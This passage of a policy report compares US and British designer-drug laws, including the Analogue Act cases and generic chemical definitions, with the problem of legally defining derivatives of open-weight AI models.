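# Designer drug laws and what they teach about governing derivatives of open-weight AI models

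## Why new drugs and modified AI models are hard to define in law

A designer drug, or new psychoactive substance, is a drug made or sold to act like a banned one while falling outside the wording of the ban. Legislatures have been writing laws against such drugs since the 1980s and still face much the same problem. When they ban a substance, chemists make a slightly different one with the same effect. Lawmakers now have a comparable problem with AI. Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download, and users produce altered versions cheaply and in very large numbers. Anyone drafting a rule for the original model has to decide which of those versions it covers and how to define them.

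### New psychoactive substances

Hexahydrocannabinol (HHC), a chemically modified form of a compound in the cannabis plant, appeared in Europe in 2022 as a legal alternative to cannabis. Early producers could start from the cannabis that shops in many countries sell openly, which contains very little THC (the plant's main intoxicant). HHC came under international control in December 2025. When the European Union's drugs agency published its annual report six months later (EUDA, 2026), two close relatives, HHC acetate and HHC-P, were on sale as replacements.

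At the end of 2025 the agency was monitoring 1,050 new psychoactive substances. Fifty were first reported to its early warning system that year, about one a week, and 27 of those were cannabinoids. Some of the substances differ only slightly. On 2 October 2025 Sweden reported 2-allyl-delta-8-THC, and Germany reported the methylcarbonate of that compound. Germany reported the acetate in December. The three molecules share a skeleton and differ only in the group attached to one oxygen atom. A statute that lists the first by name does not cover the other two unless it also includes such variants.

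The count makes the market look more varied than it is by weight. EUDA found that five substances made up almost 90 per cent of the 55 tonnes of new substances that EU authorities seized or recorded as imports in 2024. The five were HHC and four stimulants from the cathinone family.

### Weights and derivatives

An AI model's weights are the numbers, often many billions of them, that are set in training and determine how the model turns an input into an output. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and alter. A model derivative is a model that someone makes from another one, called the base model. People make derivatives in four main ways.

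- Fine-tuning continues the training on new data, usually a far smaller set than the original. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, put the typical cost at under 1 per cent of the original training. A cheaper variant leaves the base model's weights alone and trains a small add-on, an adapter.
- Merging combines the weights of two or more models arithmetically, with little or no further training.
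- Quantisation stores the weights at lower numerical precision, so that the model takes up less memory and runs faster.
- Distillation trains one model on the outputs of another. Abilities pass from the first to the second, but no weights do.

Quantisation, merging and distillation each make "derivative" hard to define for a different reason. Quantisation changes a model's stored weights, but mild quantisation leaves its behaviour nearly the same, so most people would call the result a copy. A merged model has several parents, which may come with different licences and legal duties. A distilled model can behave much like its teacher without sharing any of its weights, so a test of ancestry based only on weights would not connect the two.

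Fine-tuning can weaken the safeguards that the original developer built into a model, sometimes unintentionally. Regulators care about derivatives in large part because fine-tuning can undo what they required of the original developer.

### How many derivatives there are

Hugging Face is the largest public repository of models. *Spanner* (Ritch, 2026), a paper on measuring how closely models are related, reports that the repository held 3,265,679 models of all kinds on 23 November 2026. Of these, 441,895 were tagged for text generation.

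Wei, Kang and colleagues (2026) give the fullest count of derivatives in *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community*. They collected the records of 2,556,240 Hugging Face models in February 2026 and found a recorded parent for 750,495 of them, or 29 per cent. After cleaning the data, they counted 270,177 adapters, 243,502 fine-tuned models, 124,908 quantised models and 14,455 merges, with no category for distillation. The categories evidently overlap, since together with the base models they add up to more than the number of models in the network.

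These numbers probably understate the total by a good deal, because they depend on a field that uploaders can leave blank and nobody checks. *modelDNA* (2026), another paper on tracing ancestry, cites an earlier finding that more than 60 per cent of the models on the platform have no documented parent. Some of those are original models, but nobody knows how many.

Alibaba and Hugging Face have good data and no legal dispute with each other, yet their counts of the derivatives of one closely watched model family, Alibaba's Qwen, differ by a factor of two. Alibaba said in August 2026 that Qwen models had given rise to more than 300,000 derivatives (Fortune, 2026). Hugging Face's report from that month, quoted by Constellation Research, gives 151,448. Alibaba may be including models on other platforms or using a looser definition of a derivative.

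*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) maps the recorded relationships among 1.86 million models. One example is IBM's language model Granite 3.1, which had 18 direct derivatives, five of them fine-tuned and the rest quantised. Only two of the 18, both fine-tuned, had derivatives of their own, but those two lines brought the family to 146 derivatives over five generations. Some lines elsewhere in the data run to nearly 40 generations. On average, a parent's description page is about twice as long as its child's, and about 30 per cent of derivatives have pages whose wording marks them as automatically generated. A court or regulator trying to trace a model's origins would therefore often find the least documentation for models many generations removed from the original.

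Modified models appear far faster than new drugs. Qwen alone gained roughly 180 to 210 derivatives a day through the first seven months of 2026, by Hugging Face's count, against one new drug a week for the whole of Europe. Most of those models will matter only to their makers. Wei and colleagues found that the typical model attracts little or no further development, while a small minority attracts most of it. How often people upload a type of model is also a poor guide to how much it is used. In *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), a study of Hugging Face downloads, quantised models accounted for 4 per cent of the total and fine-tuned ones for 21 per cent.

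### How far the comparison goes

The closest published comparison found so far is an appendix to a preprint by Williams and colleagues, which looks for lessons in how regulators treat generic medicines, altered drugs, and modified aircraft, chemicals and food. Makers of medicines and aircraft apply to a regulator for permission, but someone who downloads a model's weights and retrains them at home is more like the people designer-drug law deals with, who never apply. The comparison between designer-drug law and model derivatives is otherwise this report's own, and it is weak in at least three places.

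Drug designers deliberately work around the law because the ban makes the substitute worth selling. Most people who fine-tune a model are adapting it to a language or a trade, not trying to avoid a ban. A legal definition of derivatives will therefore fail to cover some models mainly because the technology has changed, at least until the law gives people a reason to evade it.

There is also less evidence of harm from modified models than from new drugs. EUDA counted 18 deaths between June 2024 and January 2026 with confirmed exposure to orphines, one new family of synthetic opioids. In August 2025, Williams and colleagues called verifiable cases of modified models causing concrete harm "surprisingly scarce". They thought this might be because it is hard to prove that a modification caused the harm, and they expected more cases as more people modified models.

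The last difference matters most for drafting laws. A chemist can work out a drug's structure from a sample, and the structure is the same however the drug was made. Whether one AI model descends from another, however, depends on how it was made. Traces of that history often survive in the weights, but they may not survive distillation, and then no one can identify the model's family by examining the model alone.

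### Rules that catch too much or too little

Drafters in both fields cannot simply ban whatever defeats their purpose, such as preventing poisonings, so they use a proxy, a term that roughly matches that purpose. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article from the Institute for Law and AI, examines what happens when the proxy and the purpose diverge. The title comes from AI safety research, where a misspecified goal is one that a system can satisfy without doing what its designers wanted.

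The article takes two terms from the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer. A rule is over-inclusive if it covers things that its purpose does not require it to cover, and under-inclusive if it leaves out things that its purpose does require it to cover. For example, a ban on vehicles in a park is over-inclusive if the aim is to protect visitors from diesel fumes, because it also keeps out vehicles that give off none. The same ban is under-inclusive if the aim is to stop loud music, because most loudspeakers are not in vehicles.

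The article uses the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 to show how an under-inclusive term can make a law fail. Congress expected digital tape recorders to become a standard household appliance, but digital tape never caught on. The Act allowed people to copy music at home and, in return, put a royalty on the price of equipment that made digital copies. It applied to "digital audio recording devices", meaning devices able to copy "digital musical recordings". The definition of those recordings excluded anything stored on an object "in which one or more computer programs are fixed", such as a computer's hard drive. When the record industry's trade association sued the maker of the Rio, an early MP3 player, a federal appeals court held that the Act did not apply because the Rio only took files from hard drives. The judges recognized that any manufacturer might now avoid the Act by passing the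 music through a computer first, but they declined to read the words differently, and the Act was obsolete within six years.

The acetate of HHC and the detour through a hard drive each involve one small extra step that takes the object outside the legal definition, though the step makes no difference to the purpose of the law.

A drafter can still reasonably choose a proxy that gets some cases wrong in exchange for a rule that people can follow. Schauer's example is the 55-mile-an-hour speed limit. Some driving above 55 is safe and some below it is dangerous, but the limit is far easier to obey and enforce than an instruction to drive safely.

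### Six kinds of definition

The proxies that lawmakers have tried, or could try, for drugs and for models fall into six kinds.

| Kind | What a court has to decide | For drugs | For models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named list | Is this the listed item? | A schedule of substances by name | A list of named models |
| Similarity | Is it close enough to a listed item? | An analogue law | A rule covering models that closely resemble a restricted one |
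| Family | Does it belong to the described group? | A generic definition | A rule covering everything made from a given base model |
| Effect | What does it do? | A blanket ban | A rule covering any model able to do a specified dangerous task |
| Numerical threshold | Which side of the line is it on? | A maximum THC content for hemp | An amount of computation used in training |
| Purpose | What did the maker or seller mean it for? | Sale for people to consume | A model built to make abusive sexual images |

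An analogue law treats a substance as banned if it is similar enough to a listed drug, and courts decide case by case whether it is. A generic definition describes a core chemical structure and which variations on it are covered, so it bans every substance in that family, including ones no chemist has made yet. A blanket ban forbids supplying any substance that affects the mind, with listed exemptions for substances such as alcohol and medicines.

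Real statutes mix these kinds of definition, and the choice between them mostly determines who bears the uncertainty. People know where they stand under a list or a threshold, but the legislature risks drawing the line in the wrong place. A definition based on similarity or effect can cover things nobody foresaw, though the people it governs may not know they are covered until a court rules. Williams and colleagues meet the same trade-off when they ask which modifiers of AI models a law should cover. Their sample criteria include a fixed amount of computing power spent on the modification, and whether the modifier has reason to believe that the change raises risk to an unacceptable level. They expect the second sort of criterion to fit the law's aims better and need less updating, but to leave more doubt about who is in scope.

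### Four tests

Whether a definition worked is separate from whether it was well drafted. Four questions make it possible to compare laws as different as a drug schedule and an export rule.

1. Could courts apply it? Judges, juries and expert witnesses need to reach consistent answers from the wording, and a defendant needs a fair chance of working out the answer beforehand.
2. Did it catch new variants without amendment?
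3. Did it spare harmless ones? For drugs these include medicines and laboratory chemicals, and for models they include the great mass of ordinary fine-tuned and quantised versions.
4. Did it change supply? A law can fail here through evasion, when sellers bring out a variant that its words do not cover, or through displacement, when the trade moves to other sellers, places or products.

The same feature can help a law pass one test and fail another. The Audio Home Recording Act was clear enough for a court to apply fairly easily, but that clarity also left the Rio outside the law. Widening a definition to improve its performance on the second test usually worsens it on the third.

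The fourth test is the hardest to apply because it requires a guess at what would have happened without the law. For drugs, researchers can at least measure seizures, prices, poisonings and wastewater, and seized drugs are out of circulation. Model weights are easier to copy than to withdraw. When Ritch needed the model MPT-7B to test his method, it was no longer on Hugging Face under its original publisher's name, so he used a copy that another user had uploaded.

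## The US Federal Analogue Act: banning what is substantially similar

The main federal drug law in the United States, the Controlled Substances Act of 1970, lists the drugs it controls by name in five schedules. Penalties are heaviest for Schedule I, which contains the drugs that the government considers most dangerous and of no accepted medical use. In October 1986, Congress passed the Controlled Substance Analogue Enforcement Act, or Analogue Act, to cover altered versions of listed drugs. It extended the Schedule I penalties to unlisted drugs that resemble listed ones closely enough.

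### The definition

Judge Collins (2023) quotes the full three-part definition in *United States v. Galecki*, an opinion of the Ninth Circuit (the federal appeals court for the western states).

1. The substance has a chemical structure "substantially similar" to that of a drug in Schedule I or II.
2. It acts on the central nervous system as a stimulant, depressant or hallucinogen, and its effect is "substantially similar to or greater than" that of a drug in Schedule I or II.
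3. A particular person represents it as having such an effect, or intends it to have one.

A separate provision treats an analogue as a Schedule I drug "to the extent intended for human consumption". There are a few exceptions, including approved medicines. Because the third part of the definition depends on what a particular person claims or intends, the same powder can be an analogue for one seller but not another.

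Only an "or" separates the last two limbs, so on a plain reading any one of the three would be enough. Most appeals courts nevertheless require the first limb plus either the second or the third. A trial judge in New York found the grammar ambiguous, because the "which" that opens the second limb might refer to the chemical structure rather than the substance, so he relied on the Act's purpose and legislative history. The looser reading also has results that are hard to accept. Anyone who sold a harmless herb by claiming it was as strong as cocaine would be trafficking in a Schedule I drug, as would anyone who sold for human consumption a chemical relative of a listed drug that had no effect on the mind. The Supreme Court has never decided the point, but in *Galecki* the government accepted the stricter reading.

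### Two atoms apart

Most of the litigation has been about the first limb. The Constitution's guarantee of due process requires a criminal law to be clear enough for ordinary people to understand what it forbids, and specific enough to prevent arbitrary enforcement by police and prosecutors. A law that fails either requirement is void for vagueness. In *United States v. Forbes* (1992), a federal trial court in Colorado held that the Analogue Act failed this test as applied to alphaethyltryptamine. Reputable scientists disagreed even about how to compare chemical structures, so the court reasoned that a defendant could not work out in advance whether the drug was legal. That ruling did not bind other courts, and the appeals courts have rejected vagueness challenges to the Act.

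The 1,4-butanediol case best shows what the experts disagree about. The chemical is an industrial solvent that puts people into a deep sleep if they swallow it. In 2001 prosecutors charged two men with selling it, partly through a health food store in New York City. They argued that it was an analogue of GHB, a sedative that Congress had placed in Schedule I the year before. Three chemists testified, two for the defence and one from the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA). They agreed on every fact in the table below, which comes from the appeal opinion in *United States v. Roberts*, as published by FindLaw.

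| What the chemists compared | What they found | Which side relied on it |
|---|---|---|
| Two-dimensional drawing | Two hydrogen atoms where GHB has one oxygen atom | Prosecution |
| Functional group (the part of a molecule that does most to set its properties) | 1,4-butanediol is an alcohol and GHB is an acid | Defence |
| Three-dimensional shape | A straight chain against one that folds over itself | Defence |
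| Magnetic resonance spectrum, which chemists use to identify compounds | Significantly different | Defence |
| Metabolism | The body turns 1,4-butanediol into GHB in two steps | Prosecution |

The trial judge dismissed the charges, reasoning that a layperson could not compare chemical structures if chemists could not agree on how to do it. He also pointed to ten naturally occurring substances chemically related to GHB for which nobody had been prosecuted.

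The Second Circuit, the appeals court for New York, reversed him in 2004. It declined to rely on either of the government's two tests alone. The drawings were not enough, because in another case a difference of one or two atoms might change a drug completely. The court also doubted that metabolism was enough, since 1,4-butanediol becomes identical to GHB after it is swallowed, rather than similar to it. It found the two tests sufficient together, because the body's conversion of one substance into the other showed that the two-atom difference was trivial for the Act's purpose. Nobody had argued that the ten natural substances turned into GHB or had its effects, so they probably fell outside the definition.

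The court added that disagreement among experts might matter more in a less obvious case, and such cases followed. In *Demott* (2018) it held that "substantially similar" is no vaguer than many other standards that juries apply, and that juries decide as a question of fact whether a substance meets it. In *United States v. Lawton*, a short 2019 order available on FindLaw, the same court applied that ruling to α-PVP, a stimulant that prosecutors compared with MDPV, a listed drug. Diagrams of the two molecules look alike, but the body does not turn α-PVP into MDPV. Brett Lawton argued that *Roberts* required evidence of both resemblance and conversion. The court replied that the Act requires no particular kind of evidence, and that one government expert's report was enough to support his guilty plea. The combination of evidence that had defeated the vagueness challenge in *Roberts* was therefore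 only one way to prove a case.

### One company, three cannabinoids

Benjamin Galecki and Charles Burton Ritchie owned Zencense, a company that made "spice", plant material treated with a synthetic cannabinoid. It employed about 140 people by mid-2012. JWH-018 was the first compound the spice industry used widely. When the government announced that it would list JWH-018, sellers switched to AM-2201, and when it was about to list AM-2201, they switched to XLR-11 and a close relative. Federal agents searched the company's Nevada warehouse in July 2012, ten months before the government listed XLR-11. Prosecutors charged both owners with dealing in analogues, and a jury considered two of the substances.

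| Compound | Change from JWH-018 | Federal listing | Verdict on the analogue charges |
|---|---|---|---|
| JWH-018 | None | March 2011 | Not charged as an analogue |
| AM-2201 | A fluorine atom replaces a hydrogen atom | July 2012 | Not guilty |
| XLR-11 | The same fluorine swap, and a small three-sided ring group in place of a large double-ring group | May 2013 | Guilty |

Of the two drugs, AM-2201 is structurally closer to JWH-018. The Fifth Circuit (2016), in a different spice case, described a single fluorine atom as the only difference between AM-2201 and JWH-018. The jury therefore acquitted on the closer relative and convicted on the more distant one, the reverse of what the structures would suggest. Juries don't give reasons, and this one may have had doubts about AM-2201 unrelated to chemistry, such as what the owners knew at the time.

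The prosecution's chemist, Gregory Endres, testified that XLR-11 and JWH-018 share the same core, an acylindole, and that neither difference between them mattered much. Gregory Dudley, who chairs a university chemistry department, testified for the defence that the ring substitution was significant and that chemists agreed the two molecules were not substantially similar. Arthur Berrier, a former DEA research chemist, testified that he had told the agency the same while he worked there.

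These details of the testimony come from *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, in which the defence lawyers Felman, Yanes and Breslow asked the Supreme Court to hear the case. The petition is advocacy, so it names the chemists who agree with it. But a federal judge in Wisconsin had also found in 2013 that the overwhelming weight of scientific opinion was against similarity. According to the petition, Endres conceded that he applied his own criteria, that similarity was subjective, and that chemists could reasonably disagree with him.

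Chemists can disagree about whether two molecules are substantially similar without being wrong about either molecule. They compare structures for different purposes, and the features that matter depend on the purpose. Someone planning a synthesis cares about reactive groups, while someone studying a receptor cares about what fits into it. Even the government's witnesses used different criteria. Endres considered physical and chemical properties, which the DEA's own chemists do not. Felman and colleagues liken the question to asking a mathematician whether 3 is substantially similar to 4. They report that a group of independent scientists tried to settle on a method for identifying analogues and disbanded without agreeing on one.

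The Ninth Circuit upheld the convictions using a two-part test, which it offered as one way, but not the only way, to prove similarity. The two substances must share a significant core of structural features, and their remaining differences must not materially change the "relevant characteristics". A government pharmacologist had explained that some small changes to a molecule make a drug stop working altogether, an effect he called an activity cliff. But XLR-11 worked at least as well as JWH-018, and the added fluorine helped it stay in the body longer.

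This is a sensible way to decide which differences count, and a rule about similar AI models would need something like it to choose between comparing weights and comparing behaviour. But it makes the structural limb depend heavily on the effect limb. Felman and colleagues object that the shared core is an indole, an extremely common building block in drug research, so the structural limb would now exclude very little. The objection is somewhat overstated, since an acylindole is a narrower category than an indole and the court required a *significant* shared core, but it is still unclear how much must be shared.

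### "Not for human consumption"

The Act applies only to substances intended for human consumption, so a factory can still buy 1,4-butanediol as a solvent. Sellers also tried to use this limit to evade the Act. Zencense called its product potpourri and labelled the packets "not for human consumption". Staff had to call the blueberry and vanilla versions aromas, and an employee testified that anyone who called them flavours would lose their job.

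Prosecutors answered with evidence about how the business worked. Zencense charged shops about $7.50 a gram, more than 90 times what a genuine potpourri company charged, and its varieties had names like "Headhunter" and "DefCon 5 Total Annihilation". It sold mainly to smoke shops and convenience stores. The sales script had callers ask an unfamiliar retailer whether it sold pipes and end the call if it did not. The court counted the label against the owners, as one of their attempts to conceal what they were selling. Buyers evidently knew what the products were, and the same court threw out the owners' fraud convictions because prosecutors had not shown that the alleged misrepresentations were materially false to anyone who bought them.

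Congress addressed the label in the SUPPORT Act of 2018, a broad opioid law that amended the Analogue Act. The fact that a product was not marketed or labelled for human consumption is now not enough by itself to show that the seller did not intend people to consume it. The amendment also lists factors that a court may weigh, including the gap between the seller's price and the normal price of what the product is sold as, which closely matches the evidence against Zencense.

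Other sellers relied on laboratory reports. An opinion on FindLaw describes a spice business that commissioned "Does Not Contain" reports and often included them with its shipments. The reports covered drugs on the federal and state schedules but not analogues. Even when a laboratory confirms that a sample contains no scheduled drugs, it cannot determine whether a jury will consider the sample substantially similar to one.

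### What the defendant has to know

A vague definition does less damage if the law punishes only people who knew what they were doing. Justice Thomas explained in *McFadden v. United States* (2015) that the Analogue Act directs courts to treat analogues as Schedule I drugs, and that the Controlled Substances Act makes it a crime to distribute such drugs *knowingly*. Stephen McFadden had sold stimulants known as bath salts, and the Supreme Court had to decide what he needed to have known to be convicted. The Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOTUS clarifies the knowledge requirement applicable to prosecutions* (2015) summarises the Court's two answers.

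Prosecutors can prove the defendant's knowledge in two ways. They can show that he knew the substance was controlled, whether by listing or under the Analogue Act, even if he did not know which substance it was. The evidence for this can be indirect, for example that he hid his business, dodged the police, knew that the drug produced a high similar to that of a controlled substance, or knew that customs would seize it. Alternatively, they can show that he knew the structure and effect that make the substance an analogue, even if he had never heard of the Analogue Act.

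In *Supreme Court rules prosecutors must prove dealers knew synthetic drugs were illegal* (2015), JURIST expected the ruling to make convictions harder. It did help Iqbal Makkar and Gaurav Sehgal, who ran a convenience store in a small Oklahoma town. When questions arose about some incense they sold, they offered to have state officers test it and to stop selling it until the results came back, according to Justia's *United States v. Makkar* (2015). Federal prosecutors charged them anyway, and a jury convicted them. The trial judge had told jurors they could infer that the men knew the incense was similar in structure to a listed drug if the men knew it was similar in effect.

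The appeals court, in an opinion by Neil Gorsuch, who later joined the Supreme Court, held that this instruction was a plain error that required reversal. Drugs with similar effects, such as fentanyl and heroin, often have different structures. Gorsuch also noted that whether the Act was too vague remained an open question, although nobody had raised it in that case.

Galecki and Ritchie got no such help from the knowledge requirement. Collins found indirect evidence of all four kinds, including secret storage units for stock that the police might otherwise seize, and XLR-11 that arrived from China under the names of other chemicals. A saleswoman testified that the company kept changing cannabinoids because "we were just staying one step ahead of legality". The trial judge had also allowed the jury to convict on deliberate ignorance, which means being aware of a high probability that the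 substance was an analogue and deliberately not finding out. The day after the raid, Ritchie told a DEA agent that he sold incense or potpourri, and said of what people did with it afterwards, "I don't know and I don't want to know".

Under *McFadden*, ignorance of the facts is a better defense than a mistake about the law. A shopkeeper who knows no chemistry is hard to convict by the second route, but a chemist who knows a drug's structure and effects has the knowledge it requires, even if he sincerely concludes that the structure is not similar enough and a jury later disagrees. Galecki and Ritchie wanted a lawyer and a chemist to testify to advising them that XLR-11 was not an analogue. Both witnesses would have invoked their right against self-incrimination, the government declined to grant them immunity, and the jury never heard them. Their testimony would have been relevant to the first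 route, where the owners' beliefs about the law matter.

### Fair notice and the Supreme Court petition

In a petition filed in August 2024, Felman and colleagues argued that someone who had asked a chemistry professor at a major public university about XLR-11 would almost certainly have received the wrong answer. The government does not publish a list of the substances it regards as analogues, and each jury decides afresh whether a substance is an analogue. The trial judge told the *Galecki* jury that "substantially similar" had its everyday meaning, and the prosecutor told jurors that the question was for them to decide, not the chemists.

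Their best evidence is a second trial, in which prosecutors in Texas charged the Gas Pipe, a retailer that had sold Zencense products containing XLR-11, and its owners. The jury acquitted them of every Analogue Act charge. The Gas Pipe defendants may have known less than the manufacturers did, so the two verdicts do not prove that the juries disagreed about chemistry. But even after two full trials involving the same company's products, a third seller would still not have known whether XLR-11 was an analogue.

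*Brief for the United States in Opposition* (Prelogar, Argentieri and Romano, 2024) defends the Act against the charge of vagueness. It argues that criminal law often involves questions of degree and that juries regularly weigh the testimony of rival experts. It notes that the American Chemical Society assured Congress, while the Act was under consideration, that "substantially similar" structure was meaningful to scientists. The brief also argues that the requirements of similar effect and guilty knowledge narrow the offence, and that someone who deliberately goes close to the line takes the risk of crossing it. It adds that appeals courts had uniformly rejected vagueness challenges to the Act.

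The practical case for an analogue law is that a closed list would always have been one compound behind the spice industry, which moved from JWH-018 to AM-2201 to XLR-11 as each listing approached. This is a strong argument for some kind of open-ended definition, but a weaker one for leaving every application of it to a jury. The judges in *Roberts* had already suggested a compromise in a footnote, regretting that Congress had not listed the known analogues and let an official such as the Attorney General add to them. A published list would have warned sellers about the compounds on it, and prosecutors could have kept the general definition for the rest.

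The Supreme Court denied the petition on 12 November 2024 without giving reasons (*Order List*, 2024). Such a denial does not mean the Court agreed with the lower court's decision. The government had given the Court other grounds for refusing, including that the case was still going back for resentencing and that XLR-11 had been on the list of controlled substances for more than a decade.

### How long a case takes

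The opinions and briefs don't give the number of prosecutions under the Act or the cost of a trial, but their dates show how long some cases took. In *Roberts*, the appeal ruling that allowed the case to go to trial came three years after the April 2001 indictment. Lawton asked a court to dismiss his charge in September 2014, then pleaded guilty, waited for *Demott* to be decided, and lost his appeal in January 2019. The Supreme Court refused to hear the Zencense case more than twelve years after the raid on the company's warehouse.

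The *Galecki* trial involved at least five expert witnesses on chemistry and pharmacology, and on appeal the defence filed sixteen volumes of excerpts from the record. Much of that material concerned search warrants, fraud and money laundering, and would have been there whatever the drug. But when a drug is listed, a prosecutor only has to show what is in the packet. Congress has since banned fentanyl-related substances as a class, so prosecutors no longer have to argue that those drugs are substantially similar to a listed one.

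### The Act on the four tests

Courts can apply the Act in the sense that juries return verdicts and appeals judges keep upholding it. It does badly on consistency and advance warning. Both sides' chemists in *Galecki* agreed that the central question had no objective answer, and the sentences at stake were 20 years each. According to the petition, the trial judge said that a seller might not know he was breaking the law until the jury decided he had. The Act passes the first test only for cases like *Roberts*, where the resemblance is close and there is independent evidence that the difference does not matter.

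The Analogue Act does much better at catching new variants. Prosecutors could charge the sale of XLR-11 without waiting for an amendment, and Zencense's owners went to prison for selling a compound that was on no federal list when they sold it. The Act's weakness is that a conviction settles only that case. XLR-11 became reliably illegal across the country when the government listed it in May 2013, long before any appeals court had ruled on whether it was an analogue.

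The Act mostly leaves harmless substances alone, mainly because it requires more than a similar structure. It doesn't cover a solvent that nobody means to drink, or a close chemical relative of a controlled drug that has no comparable effect. None of the cases here involved prosecuting a laboratory or manufacturer for ordinary industrial use. The people at risk were small retailers like Makkar and Sehgal, who had no means of judging what they were selling.

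The evidence on supply is the least encouraging, although it comes largely from one industry. The Act was 24 years old when Zencense opened. From May to August 2012, one of its salespeople earned between $100,000 and $125,000 in commission at 5 per cent, which implies sales of at least $2 million. The spice companies changed compounds when one was about to be listed, and supplied laboratory reports that checked products against the lists. They apparently treated the lists as binding and the Analogue Act as a business risk. The Act may have kept some sellers out of the trade, and court records would not show them. Among those who stayed in, its main visible effect was on their packaging and the words they used.

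## Britain's generic definitions: banning a chemical family by its structure

Britain's main drug law, the Misuse of Drugs Act 1971, names many drugs one at a time, as the American schedules do. For some groups, it instead uses a generic definition, which describes a whole family of banned molecules. A court then checks whether a new drug fits that description, rather than deciding how closely it resembles an old one.

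The Act puts drugs in Class A, B or C, with the heaviest penalties for Class A. Ministers add drugs by an order that Parliament must approve, and they must first consult the Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs (ACMD), an independent expert body. In practice the council also drafts the definitions. Separate regulations set out who may lawfully handle a banned drug. Drugs with no recognised medical use go into Schedule 1 of those regulations, and even a university laboratory needs a licence from the Home Office (the interior ministry) to keep them.

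### How a definition is built

One of Britain's definitions starts from JWH-018, the listed drug in *Galecki*. *Circular 009/2019* (2019), a Home Office notice about a change in the law, gives the full wording. The drafters divided the molecule into four parts and listed the replacements for each part that keep a compound in the family.

| Part of JWH-018 | Listed replacements | Options, counting the original |
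|---|---|---|
| Core ring (indole) | 10 | 11 |
| Side chain (pentyl) | 8, one of which already includes the original | 8 |
| Link between core and end group (methanone) | 5 | 6 |
| End group (naphthyl, a double ring) | 18 | 19 |

A compound belongs to the family if its parts are connected "in a similar manner" to those of JWH-018 and each part is either the original or a listed replacement. The options for the four parts give 11 × 8 × 6 × 19 = 10,032 compounds.

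Some of those combinations may be impossible to make, but the true total is still much higher. Several entries each cover many structures; "alkyl", for example, includes carbon chains of many lengths. The definition also covers compounds with extra atoms or small groups attached, and the current version lists six kinds that may appear "to any extent". Even if a compound could carry only one of these, in only one place, there would be seven possibilities (one of the six kinds, or nothing), and the total would rise to 70,224. In 2019 a member of the House of Lords asked how many harmless compounds the definition would still cover. The minister replied that the nature of a generic definition made an exact number impossible, according to Hansard's *Monday 15th July 2019* (2019), the official record of the debate.

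These lists cover both of the differences between JWH-018 and XLR-11 that divided the chemists in *Galecki*. The added fluorine atom is a halide, one of the six listed extras, and the three-sided ring is a cycloalkyl group, one of the 18 listed end groups. Experts for both sides would have to agree on that, however similar they thought the molecules were. The phrase "in a similar manner" leaves lawyers something to argue about, but much less than a test based entirely on similarity.

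### From coca derivatives to naphyrone

The method is older than the modern trade in designer drugs. The Act's entry for ecgonine, a close chemical relative of cocaine, also covers ecgonine derivatives that can be converted into ecgonine or cocaine. In 1977 Parliament added structural definitions for the tryptamine and phenethylamine families. Ecstasy is a phenethylamine, so it was already illegal in Britain when it became popular a decade later. A 1986 order added similar definitions for relatives of the opioids fentanyl and pethidine.

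In 2010, a modern definition quickly proved too narrow for the first time. On 16 April, Britain banned mephedrone, a stimulant that shops and websites sold as a "legal high", along with other drugs in the cathinone family. Naphyrone, sold as NRG-1, is also a cathinone, but it has a double ring where the April wording required a single one. The government laid a second order before Parliament on 12 July, 87 days after the first ban began, and the Lords considered it nine days later, according to Hansard's *Motion to Approve* (2010). The ban on naphyrone and its relatives followed that month.

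Sellers can read a generic definition as easily as a court can, and the naphyrone episode shows how little they need to change a compound to put it outside one. Britain closed that gap faster than any other in its record, and the others took years to close.

### Three definitions of synthetic cannabinoids

In its 2009 report on spice, the ACMD noted that only a few synthetic cannabinoids had appeared so far, but it looked for wording that manufacturers could not easily evade by switching compounds. The Home Office's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Misuse of Drugs Act 1971 (Amendment) Order 2019* (2019) gives the later history.

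The first controls on synthetic cannabinoids took effect at the end of 2009. They covered some named compounds and groups of related ones, based on what was then on sale. Manufacturers moved to a second generation of compounds outside those groups, and a wider definition covered these in early 2013. A third generation then replaced the second. By November 2014 the ACMD had found these newer compounds in smoking mixtures and e-cigarette liquids, and had sent ministers the definition built on JWH-018, which became law on 14 December 2016.

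Samples from prisons give an idea of what was on the market in the meantime. In 2015/16 a Home Office monitoring scheme analysed 386 suspect samples from 20 prisons and found new psychoactive substances in 260 of them, almost all synthetic cannabinoids. The scheme detected new substances outside the Act 426 times and new substances within it only six times (Home Office, 2018). The three most common compounds are now all illegal under the Act. The council had written a definition for the third generation before any of those samples reached a laboratory, so much of the delay came after the drafting.

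New drugs have since fallen outside the 2016 definition as well. Cumyl-PeGaClone, a fourth-generation compound, has a core that is not on the list. In April 2021 the United Nations added it to the drugs that countries must control and gave them up to six months to comply. Britain banned it by name in March 2024 (*Fourteen nitazenes made Class A controlled drugs*, The Pharmaceutical Journal). In *'Semi-synthetic' cannabinoids* (ACMD, 2025), the council looked among compounds closely related to THC, a group that includes HHC, for harmful ones that the cannabinoid definition missed.

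| Definition | In force | What fell outside it | When the Act covered that |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cannabinoids, first | End of 2009 | Second generation | Early 2013 |
| Cathinones | April 2010 | Naphyrone | July 2010 |
| Cannabinoids, second | Early 2013 | Third generation | December 2016 |
| Cannabinoids, third | December 2016 | Cumyl-PeGaClone | March 2024, by name |

### A definition that covered cholesterol pills

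The third cannabinoid definition was also too broad. ACMD's 2014 draft unintentionally covered zafirlukast, the active ingredient of a licensed asthma medicine, and two opioids that were already in Class A. In March 2015 ACMD proposed exempting them by name, according to its *Further advice on the third generation synthetic cannabinoids* (2016). The text that became law exempted the two opioids and ten medicines, including atorvastatin, which is prescribed for high cholesterol, and losartan, for high blood pressure.

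Most of the trouble came from the word "univalent". The 2016 wording allowed any of the four parts to carry "one or more univalent substituents", meaning any atom or group that attaches by a single bond, which covers a great many of the things chemists attach to molecules. The drafters exempted medicines by name, but they could not do the same for the compounds in drug companies' research libraries, whose structures are often confidential. A list of exempt AI models would have a similar gap, since many derivatives never leave their makers' computers.

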